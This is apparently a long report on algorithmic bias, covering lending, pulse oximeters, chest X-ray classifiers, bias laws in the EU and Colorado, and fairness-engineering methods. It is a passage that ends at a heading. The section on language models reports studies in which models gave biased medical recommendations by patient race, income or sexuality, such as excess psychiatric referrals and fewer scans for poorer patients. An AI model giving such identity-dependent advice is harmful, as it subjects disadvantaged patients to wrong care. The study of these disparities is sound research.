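In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Similar concerns about education data had led Upstart, an online lender, to accept an outside review in 2020.

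The settlement required Earnest to test its models and document how it governs them, but no court ruled on the allegations. A college's default rate may well help predict whether a former student repays, so Earnest might have been able to argue business necessity. Cases like this have mattered more since April 2025, when the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

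### Medical devices and images

Hospitals can often check a medical device against the patient's true condition. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken from the same patients within ten minutes of each reading.

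Pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96% would usually reassure a doctor. When oximeters at a Michigan hospital gave readings in that range, blood tests showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. A 2022 study of COVID-19 patients by Fawzy and colleagues found that this kind of error could delay care. At any given time, doctors relying on the oximeter were 29% less likely to recognize that a Black patient qualified for treatment than that a White patient did.

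The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with draft guidance in January 2025. Its 2013 guidance had let manufacturers test an oximeter on as few as ten people, including two with dark skin. The draft recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers. Better tests of new devices also do not correct the oximeters hospitals already own or the readings in old medical records, and a model trained on those readings will learn their errors.

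Image classifiers can also miss illness more often in some groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on three public collections with more than 700,000 chest X-rays. The classifiers labeled sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were women, Black or Hispanic, under 20, or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. This error was even more common in some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

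Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that flaws in the data could produce the same pattern. Disease rates differed between the groups, and software had extracted the diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports. If that software made more mistakes for some groups, the classifiers could appear biased because the labels were wrong.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) compared newer classifiers with board-certified radiologists. Across five collections of chest X-rays, the models under-diagnosed marginalized groups more than the radiologists did, especially groups such as Black women. This makes it less likely that the labels alone explain the bias. Developers can reduce such gaps during training, but a correction that works at one hospital may not work at another.

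Many people who build health models may never look for these gaps. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health. About 79% reported little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness, about 70% had few or no opportunities for training in it, and few formally assessed their models for it. The sample was small and not random, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

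### Language models and patient identity

The largest experiment on medical advice from language models is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar and colleagues published in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions that gave the same symptoms but described the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality or gender identity differently or not at all. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

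The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQ+. For some LGBTQ+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for poorer patients with the same symptoms.

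Some of these errors subject disadvantaged patients to unnecessary psychiatric assessments or invasive procedures, which can do harm just as withheld care can. A hospital that checked only whether each group received equally urgent care could therefore miss part of the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran later found no significant differences by patient identity in how newer models triaged patients. However, their study signaled identity only through names, whereas Omar and colleagues stated it outright, as is common in medical records.

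### Model, data or world

When a gap comes from the model, its developer can address it directly. A language model that recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for a poor one with the same symptoms needs to be retrained or used for a different task. Developers can also create a gap when they decide what to calculate. One widely used care-management algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs, and older equations for kidney function included an adjustment for race.

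Thin credit files and inaccurate oxygen readings are problems with the data. Blattner and Nelson's fixes failed, which suggests that retraining a model on the same records will achieve little. Lenders therefore need more information about applicants with thin files, and hospitals need better sensors. The cause of the chest X-ray errors is less clear, because unreliable labels could account for some of them.

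Much of the gap in mortgage denials comes from differences in applicants' finances. García and Garriga found that the overall denial rate rose from 12.2% in 2021 to 15.7% in 2023, as higher interest rates increased monthly payments and pushed more people past lenders' debt limits. Black applicants already had larger debts relative to income, so a rise in rates can exclude more of them even if lenders treat everyone alike. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that tougher enforcement of fair-lending law can do little more to reduce the gap. They suggest helping minority applicants improve their credit records, and note that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market, may have caused some of the financial differences.

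## The case for duties to test, disclose and oversee

A language model whose output changes with a patient's income needs a different repair from a credit file with too little data. Most policy and industry bodies therefore recommend duties rather than a particular correction. They want whoever builds or uses a system to look for bias, record what they find, tell the people affected, and let a person overrule the software.

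One reason for these duties is that no single measure of fairness suits every decision, and the common measures conflict when base rates differ between groups. Brookings cites the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US judges use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica criticized its unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, while the developer, Northpointe, defended it on predictive parity. Brookings concludes that someone has to decide which measure matters in a given setting, and that a software engineer cannot do so with a formula.

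The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for the UK government after studying recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It recommended that each sector work out its own detailed standards. It also warned against examining an algorithm in isolation, because the people and procedures around it can add or remove bias. Unlike a mathematical condition on the model, a duty on the whole organization covers those people and procedures too.

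Supporters also argue that organizations seldom look for bias unless someone makes them. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that many knew about the risk but not what to do about it. Often they had no data on the race or sex of the people they were judging, partly because they wrongly believed that data protection law forbade them to collect it. Firms also have a reason to avoid testing, since a test that finds a disparity may become evidence in a lawsuit. Requiring every firm to test removes the advantage of not knowing.

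A British court has already enforced a duty to check for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police, which had trialled live facial recognition, had broken its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. There was no evidence that the software was biased, so a claimant who had to prove unequal outcomes would probably have lost. The equality duty applies only to public bodies.

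Brookings cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example of what testing can achieve. The county began scoring child-abuse referrals by computer in 2016 and commissioned outside evaluations. The evaluators found that white children with the highest risk scores were less likely to be taken from their homes than Black children with similar scores. The county took the findings into account when it rebuilt the tool in 2018. The county chose to be evaluated, however, so we can learn little from its experience about companies that resist scrutiny.

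### What the voluntary texts ask for

Brookings published its recommendations in 2019, after two roundtables with 40 people from universities, companies and civil society. The main one is a bias impact statement, a set of questions that operators of an algorithm would answer while designing it. They would have to say who will be affected, whether the training data are diverse and reliable, how they will detect bias, how much bias will trigger a correction, and what they will do if the results are bad. Brookings wants diverse teams to do this work, with lawyers and communications staff alongside the engineers. It also recommends regular audits after launch.

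All of this would be voluntary, and a company could keep its bias impact statement private. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, had proposed a stricter assessment for government agencies, with outside review and a public comment period. Brookings asked Congress to clarify how civil rights law applies to online decisions and to create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under temporarily relaxed rules. It also suggested protecting companies from liability when they collect sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft fund Brookings, and employees of three of them joined the roundtables, though Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings.

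The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation addressed its 17 recommendations mainly to government and regulators. It wanted the government to explain what the Equality Act requires of organizations that use algorithms, including which technical corrections are lawful. Regulators would develop tools such as audit standards and certification. Public bodies would have to publish how they use algorithms in significant decisions and what they do to ensure fair treatment. Companies that sell to government would face contract terms on transparency and continued fairness testing. Other companies got only guidance, which advised boards to put someone in charge of monitoring outcomes and to decide deliberately how much human involvement a decision needs. The Centre saw no need yet for a new regulator or new primary legislation.

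The White House went further in 2022 with its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out what should happen after a test finds a disparity. Its main expectations of developers and users were:

- Before launch, test the inputs for proxies and remove any that turn up, or at least limit their weight.
- Measure disparities on a broad set of metrics, both before launch and in use.
- Compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact.
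- Write down any disparity that remains and the justification for using the system anyway. If it is too large and cannot be reduced, reconsider using the system at all.
- Allow independent evaluation, and publish an impact assessment whenever possible.

The Blueprint was never binding, and it now survives only on an archived website.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has also published voluntary guidance. Its Special Publication 1270 sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and warns that better datasets address only part of the problem. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organizations to govern, map, measure and manage risks, including harmful bias. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

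Standards bodies have written more detailed procedures for engineers. Under IEEE 7003-2024, developers keep a "bias profile", a running record of who a system affects, which biases they considered and how they responded. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to treat unwanted bias at each stage of building a model that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. Neither standard specifies how much disparity is acceptable.

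Large employers have their own program, Algorithmic Bias Safeguards for the Workforce. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, wrote it as a questionnaire for companies buying software to evaluate workers. Vendors describe their training data, how they trained the model, which biases they found and what they did about them. A big customer can refuse to buy until it gets good answers, which gives it more leverage than any job applicant has. But the answers go to the buyer, whose interests may differ from the applicant's.

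### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes many of these recommendations compulsory. It classes software for recruiting workers or assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many medical systems, and divides the duties between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. Three of them bear most directly on bias:

- **Data.** Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.
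- **Oversight.** Providers must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it.
- **Impact assessment.** Some deployers must describe, before first use, which groups the system will affect, how it could harm their rights, and what they will do if that happens. This covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

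An ordinary private employer that buys a résumé screener has to oversee it but does not have to assess its effect on applicants' rights, while a bank that scores borrowers has to do both.

Companies do not yet have to comply with most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported had entered into force in July, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were running late.

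### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the first US state law of this kind. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, among others.

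"Reasonable care" is vague, so the act tied it to specific steps. If a deployer ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and gave the required notices, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to NAAG's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

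In his signing letter, quoted in CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*, Governor Jared Polis worried about the act's effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" in the state and asked lawmakers to revisit it before it took effect. He and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, also objected to a patchwork of state rules. Lawmakers failed twice in 2025 to agree on a revision and instead postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026.

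Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI act on April 9, 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that building a model is an "expressive act", so a state interferes with free speech when it makes a company change its training data or system prompts. xAI's other claims were that the act was too vague, regulated businesses outside Colorado, and denied people equal protection of the law, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

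The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI rule, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that companies required to prevent unintended disparate impact will treat people differently by race or sex to even out the results. It also objected to an exemption for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department added in its complaint, quoted in Prentzel's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026), that the paperwork would burden small businesses and start-ups most.

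If the argument about compelled discrimination is right, it would also count against the disparate-impact liability that US employers have faced since 1971. Colorado's act also required reasonable care, not equal outcomes. A company could often show care by correcting bad data or dropping an input it did not need, without considering anyone's race. Still, a cautious company might find it simpler to adjust its results until the groups matched, and the act did little to rule that out. The objection about small businesses is easier to accept, since an impact assessment costs a small firm proportionately more.

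No court decided these questions before the legislature replaced the act. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement that Weiser would not enforce the act against xAI while the court considered a request to block it. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a court order suspended enforcement on April 27.

### The 2026 replacement

Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both, called "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Supporters still saw discrimination as the issue. The senate president, James Coleman, recalled applying for a job under the name Rashad and hearing nothing, then getting the same job two weeks later as James.

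| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No |
| Risk program, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell people that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
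| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and where it should not be used. Deployers must explain an adverse decision, and the system's part in it, in plain language within 30 days. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years. The human reviewer must be trained and have the power to override the decision, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software.

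The act no longer requires anyone to look for bias. A rejected applicant will learn that software scored her, but nobody has to calculate whether it gives older applicants lower scores. The notice could still help her sue, because she can ask for the names of the product and its developer. State discrimination law still applies, and the act divides fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party, which would make it harder for a vendor in Workday's position to leave all the liability to its customers.

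Coverage is uneven across sectors. Employers get no general exemption. Lenders can mostly rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires. Hospitals and other health care providers in Colorado are largely exempt, except in their own hiring and in decisions about financial assistance for patients. Medical devices under FDA oversight are also largely exempt. Enforcement may be thin too. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee.

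*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy and civil rights group EPIC, criticizes the loss of the testing requirements, the many exemptions, and individuals' inability to sue under the act. The case for the compromise is that it can take effect, which the stronger law never did. Even that is not fully certain, because the xAI suit was still open in October (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), although the repeal removed most of what the suit challenged.

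California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. They apply only where software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company can therefore avoid them by employing a reviewer who understands the output, weighs it against other information and has authority to change the result. Colorado's law also covers tools that only assist a decision, so having a reviewer does not by itself exempt a system.

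That makes it important to establish when software has influenced a reviewer. Weiser's draft rules of October 2026 presume that it has if the reviewer saw the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons. This is true, but the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer examined the case independently. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply and opposes giving people their actual scores, which it says could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. EPIC told the same hearing that the draft still leaves companies too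 many ways to avoid responsibility.

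## The case for building fairness constraints into the model

Testing a résumé screener, publishing the results and training a reviewer do not change how the software scores applicants. Fairness engineers would change the scores or the decisions themselves. In their view, anyone who can measure a disparity can write a limit on it as a mathematical condition, build the most accurate model that meets the condition, and check the result on new data.

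A fairness constraint gives a developer a more definite target than a duty of "reasonable care". Someone still has to choose which disparity to limit and by how much, since the common fairness criteria conflict and meeting any of them can reduce accuracy. The developer can then change the training data, the training process or the finished model's output to meet the constraint.

### Before training: reweighing the records

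In reweighing, a method that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, some past records count for more than others. The developer gives each record a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the earlier lending example, half of the applicants belong to group A and 70% of all applicants would repay. If group and repayment were unrelated, 35% of applicants would be repayers from A. The actual share is 40%, so each repayer from A gets a weight of 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875.

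| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| A, would default | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B, would repay | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| B, would default | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data, 70% of each group repays. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records.

Reweighing removes the link between group and repayment but leaves the links between group and the other information in the file. If applicants in group B have lower incomes on average and income predicts repayment, the model will probably still approve fewer of them. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested reweighing on several datasets and found that it often left a substantial disparity.

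### During training: the reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method that goes on adjusting the weights until the model meets the condition. If the condition is demographic parity, the developer looks for a decision rule Q that solves this problem:

minimize err(Q), subject to |P(approve | group) − P(approve)| ≤ ε for every group

Here err(Q) is the share of people the rule misjudges, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. The rule may combine several models, picking one at random for each applicant.

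To solve the problem, the algorithm attaches a penalty λ to each limit and combines everything into one quantity:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − ε)

Each group has two penalties, one for an approval rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. The algorithm looks for a balance between a model that makes L as small as possible and penalties that make it as large as possible:

1. Start with equal penalties, which cancel out, and train an ordinary model.
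2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate, and raise the penalties on any limits the model breaks.
3. Convert the penalties into new weights for the training records, and train again.
4. Repeat until further changes would make almost no difference. The final rule is a mixture of all the models trained along the way.

Suppose every mistake adds 1 to the loss, and the penalties add 0.2 for each approval in group A and subtract 0.2 for each approval in group B. For someone in A who would repay, refusal adds 1 and approval adds 0.2, so the record's weight in training is the difference, 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 for A's defaulters, 1.2 for B's repayers and 0.8 for B's defaulters. Reweighing shifts weights in the same directions, but it sets them once, from the data alone, while the reductions method adjusts them after checking the trained model's decisions.

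The method works with almost any learning algorithm. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the underlying algorithm only has to train and predict, and needs no information about the constraint or the protected attribute. The method can also enforce equalized odds, but not predictive parity, because predictive parity is measured among the people the model selects, and that group changes whenever the model does.

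Agarwal and colleagues proved that the final rule comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraint. The guarantee is looser for groups with few records, because the developer can't estimate their approval rates precisely. Developers who don't want a random element can try a range of fixed penalties and keep the best single model, though this becomes too slow with more than a few groups.

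### After training: separate thresholds and randomization

A developer can also leave the model alone and change how its scores become decisions. Hardt and colleagues do this by giving each group its own threshold. For equal opportunity, the developer sets the thresholds so that every group has the same true-positive rate, and chooses the rate that minimizes the total loss from mistakes.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because one threshold per group usually can't match both the true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow two thresholds per group. Applicants who score above both get the loan, those who score below both don't, and a weighted coin flip decides for those in between.

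The lending example shows what the randomization does. The lender's true-positive rates already match, but its false-positive rate is 40% in A and only 15% in B. If the lender has only its yes-or-no decisions to work with, it can equalize both rates by changing some decisions in B at random. It approves 120 of the 400 people it had refused, and refuses 20 of the 600 it had approved. On average, B ends up like this:

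| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 |
| Approved, and would repay | 540 | 540 |
| Approved, but would default | 60 | 160 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 40% |

This is the cheapest such correction if a bad loan costs the lender about four and a half times as much as a missed good one, as in the credit-score case. It also raises B's approval rate to 87.5% of A's. On balance, though, the 100 additional loans all go to people who will default. The lender has met equalized odds by making its decisions about B as inaccurate as its decisions about A. With the underlying scores, it could probably do better by moving the thresholds.

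Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds holds every group to the accuracy of the group that is hardest to predict. They see this as a useful incentive, because the cost of poor predictions falls on the lender, which can pay for better data, rather than on applicants, who can't. They also advise developers to improve the data first and adjust thresholds only when they can't improve it further.

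### Who has to know what

The methods differ in when they need the protected attribute, and this can decide which of them an organization is able to use.

| Method | Group of each person in past records | Group of each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Needed | Not needed |
| Reductions | Needed | Not needed |
| Group thresholds | Needed in summary form, to set the thresholds | Needed |

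A lender can't apply different thresholds by race if it doesn't record race or isn't allowed to use it in decisions. US law may forbid such thresholds even when the lender knows each applicant's race. On the other hand, setting thresholds requires only summary statistics about past cases, so the developer can do it without access to anyone's full file.

### Which method works best

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing and group thresholds on four datasets. It generally matched or outperformed both. Thresholds removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method.

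Cruz and Hardt (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* after training more than 11,000 models on six datasets. Hardt also helped develop the threshold method. Cruz and Hardt argued that two mistakes had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers had often required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because it started from a better model.

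To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to set thresholds that allow any chosen level of disparity. For the second, they took each trained model, including those trained with fairness constraints, and reset its group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then picked the most accurate model for each dataset and adjusted its thresholds to reach every level of disparity.

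The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. The comparison included two methods that change the data and three that change training, each with many settings. The methods that change the data did worst. One version of the reductions method did comparatively well, but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. This is consistent with the main finding, because the method helped by producing better scores, which Cruz and Hardt could then adjust with thresholds like any others. The scores may have been better because these methods use more computing power.

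The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its thresholds produces a model close to the best possible one that satisfies equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt tested this only on tabular survey data, with equalized odds as the criterion and race as the protected attribute in the main tests. Their results may not carry over to medical images or résumé text. They also don't help an organization that can't use the protected attribute when it makes decisions. Its only option may be a method applied before or during training.

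Developers' habits don't match these findings. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% of the GitHub projects studied changed the training data and only 17.2% adjusted the model's output. The most common approach was resampling, which changes how often records appear in the data. Cruz and Hardt tested neither resampling nor reweighing, so their poor results for other data methods don't show whether these developers chose badly. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) notes that data methods have lacked standard evaluation tools, and offers software for comparing them. Researchers still test methods from every stage. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) includes eight established methods, some of which combine several models or stages.

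### Old datasets and small groups

Critics object, with some justification, that fairness research relies on a few old datasets. Agarwal and colleagues used census records on income, the COMPAS reoffending data, a study of law graduates published in 1998 and a Dutch census from 2001. Another popular dataset, German Credit, covers only 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex. Cruz and Hardt excluded it for these reasons, and excluded COMPAS because other researchers had found serious problems with how its data were collected.

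Their five main datasets come instead from the 2018 American Community Survey and contain between 600,000 and 2.3 million records each, and a sixth comes from a survey of medical spending. This largely answers the complaint about age and size, but the tasks are still stand-ins for real decisions. Models predicted, for example, whether someone had a high income, a long commute or public health insurance. The survey also records the outcome for everyone, while a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The datasets are good enough for comparing methods, but they don't show how well any method would work on a bank's own applicants.

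Anyone can check whether a model meets a fairness constraint only if there is enough data on each group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures with fixed cutoffs often mistake noise for violations in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, and can miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and identify when there is too little data to decide. Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment, as when a model penalizes a group on one input and favors it on another, and the two effects cancel out.

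### LinkedIn's candidate search

LinkedIn has tried post-processing on real users. Recruiters use its Talent Search to find people with particular skills, and a model ranks the matches by how likely they are to lead to a hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how the company re-ranked these results by gender:

1. Find everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria, and calculate the shares of men and women among them.
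2. Set a minimum and maximum for each gender at every point in the list. If 40% of the matches are women, the top three must include one or two women, and the top ten must include four.
3. Fill the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, take its highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from any gender still below its maximum.

LinkedIn chose to re-rank because it could use the same component with any model and run it last, after other rules had removed people such as the recruiter's own colleagues. The version it used is guaranteed to meet the minimums only when there are three or fewer groups, so gender was an easier case than race or combinations of gender and age.

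In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked results to a random half of the recruiters. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 candidates, the less well represented gender rose from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

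LinkedIn's test is stronger evidence than a benchmark, because recruiters could have lost interest in the re-ranked lists and apparently didn't. But LinkedIn ran the test itself, and because it counted messages, the test doesn't show whether more women were hired. The method also relies on the recruiter's search criteria to define who is qualified. MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that men list more skills than women, including skills they are less proficient in. A search for those skills may therefore find too few women, and re-ranking would preserve the shortfall.

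It is unclear whether LinkedIn still re-ranks candidates this way. The company's fairness framework, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), made predictive parity the default standard for models that distribute scarce opportunities. It listed re-ranking as one possible addition to the product, along with messages telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in a search. When a model itself falls short, engineers are to look first for a fix that doesn't use demographic data. If they find none, they should generally prefer to adjust the model's output rather than its training, because the effects are easier to see.

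An outside audit found less balanced results than LinkedIn had reported. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates between December 2024 and May 2025, and inferred gender mostly from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women were underrepresented among the top 25, though the gap mostly disappeared by about 75th place. Women were also more likely than men to drop out of the top 50 from one day to another.

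Behzad and colleagues interpreted the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn probably still adjusts rankings by gender, but less effectively at the top. The evidence for this is weak. Several of the lists had fewer than 200 people, and the share of women in the top part of a short list has to approach their share in the whole list as the top part grows. The auditors also used a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates, and their 12 most complete searches are a tiny sample. Still, the 2018 method should have kept even the top 25 close to balanced, so either LinkedIn has changed the system or the auditors saw a different set of candidates from the one the system balances.

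LinkedIn measures fairness, including by race, even though only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how. The company estimates the probability that a member belongs to each racial group from their surname and location, and combines this with the self-reported data after adding random noise. One team holds these estimates and another holds the model's scores. They exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only the group totals, and then delete the individual estimates.

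LinkedIn can use this system to find out whether a ranking disadvantages Black members as a group, but not to re-rank candidates. Re-ranking would require assigning a race to each candidate, which the designers ruled out.

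## The case for a duty to search for less discriminatory models

LinkedIn can calculate how a ranking treats Black members as a group, but it does not assign a race to individual candidates. A company in that position can still reduce a disparity by building several models, comparing their results by group, and using the one with the smallest gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that employers, lenders and housing providers should have a legal duty to do this before they deploy a model with a disparate impact.

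The argument for a duty to search for less discriminatory models has four premises. First, many models are about equally accurate. Second, these models differ in disparate impact. Third, US law already holds a firm liable if it refuses to adopt an equally good practice that discriminates less. Fourth, the developer is in the best position to look for such a practice.

### The four premises

Research on model multiplicity shows that the same data can produce different models that are about equally accurate. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, so a change made for fairness need not reduce accuracy. Companies often assume that it must, because they believe their data lead to one correct model. Black and colleagues treat models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than a small margin. Developers can easily produce such models, and may only need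 to change the inputs or the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

Equally accurate models can have very different effects on groups. The lender in the earlier example approved 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Suppose it retrains its model and gets this alternative:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 800 | 760 |
| Approved in B | 600 | 640 |
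| Approved, but would default (A + B) | 80 + 60 = 140 | 60 + 80 = 140 |
| Refused, but would repay (A + B) | 80 + 60 = 140 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 12 points |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The lender makes the same number of loans and the same number of each kind of mistake, but the ratio now passes the four-fifths rule. The alternative's drawback is that reliable payers, who used to have a 90% chance of approval in both groups, now have an 87.5% chance in A and a 93% chance in B. Black and colleagues compare models by selection rates because disparate-impact law does.

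The legal premise rests on the third step of a disparate-impact case, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives. Courts disagree about how effective the alternative must be. Some require it to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. Black and colleagues adopt the stricter standard, equal accuracy, to show that alternatives are likely to exist even under it.

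Plaintiffs can rarely find less discriminatory models themselves. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both. The Workday plaintiffs could not even get the company's bias tests. A developer has all of this and already compares many models for accuracy, so comparing their disparities adds little work.

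### What the duty would require

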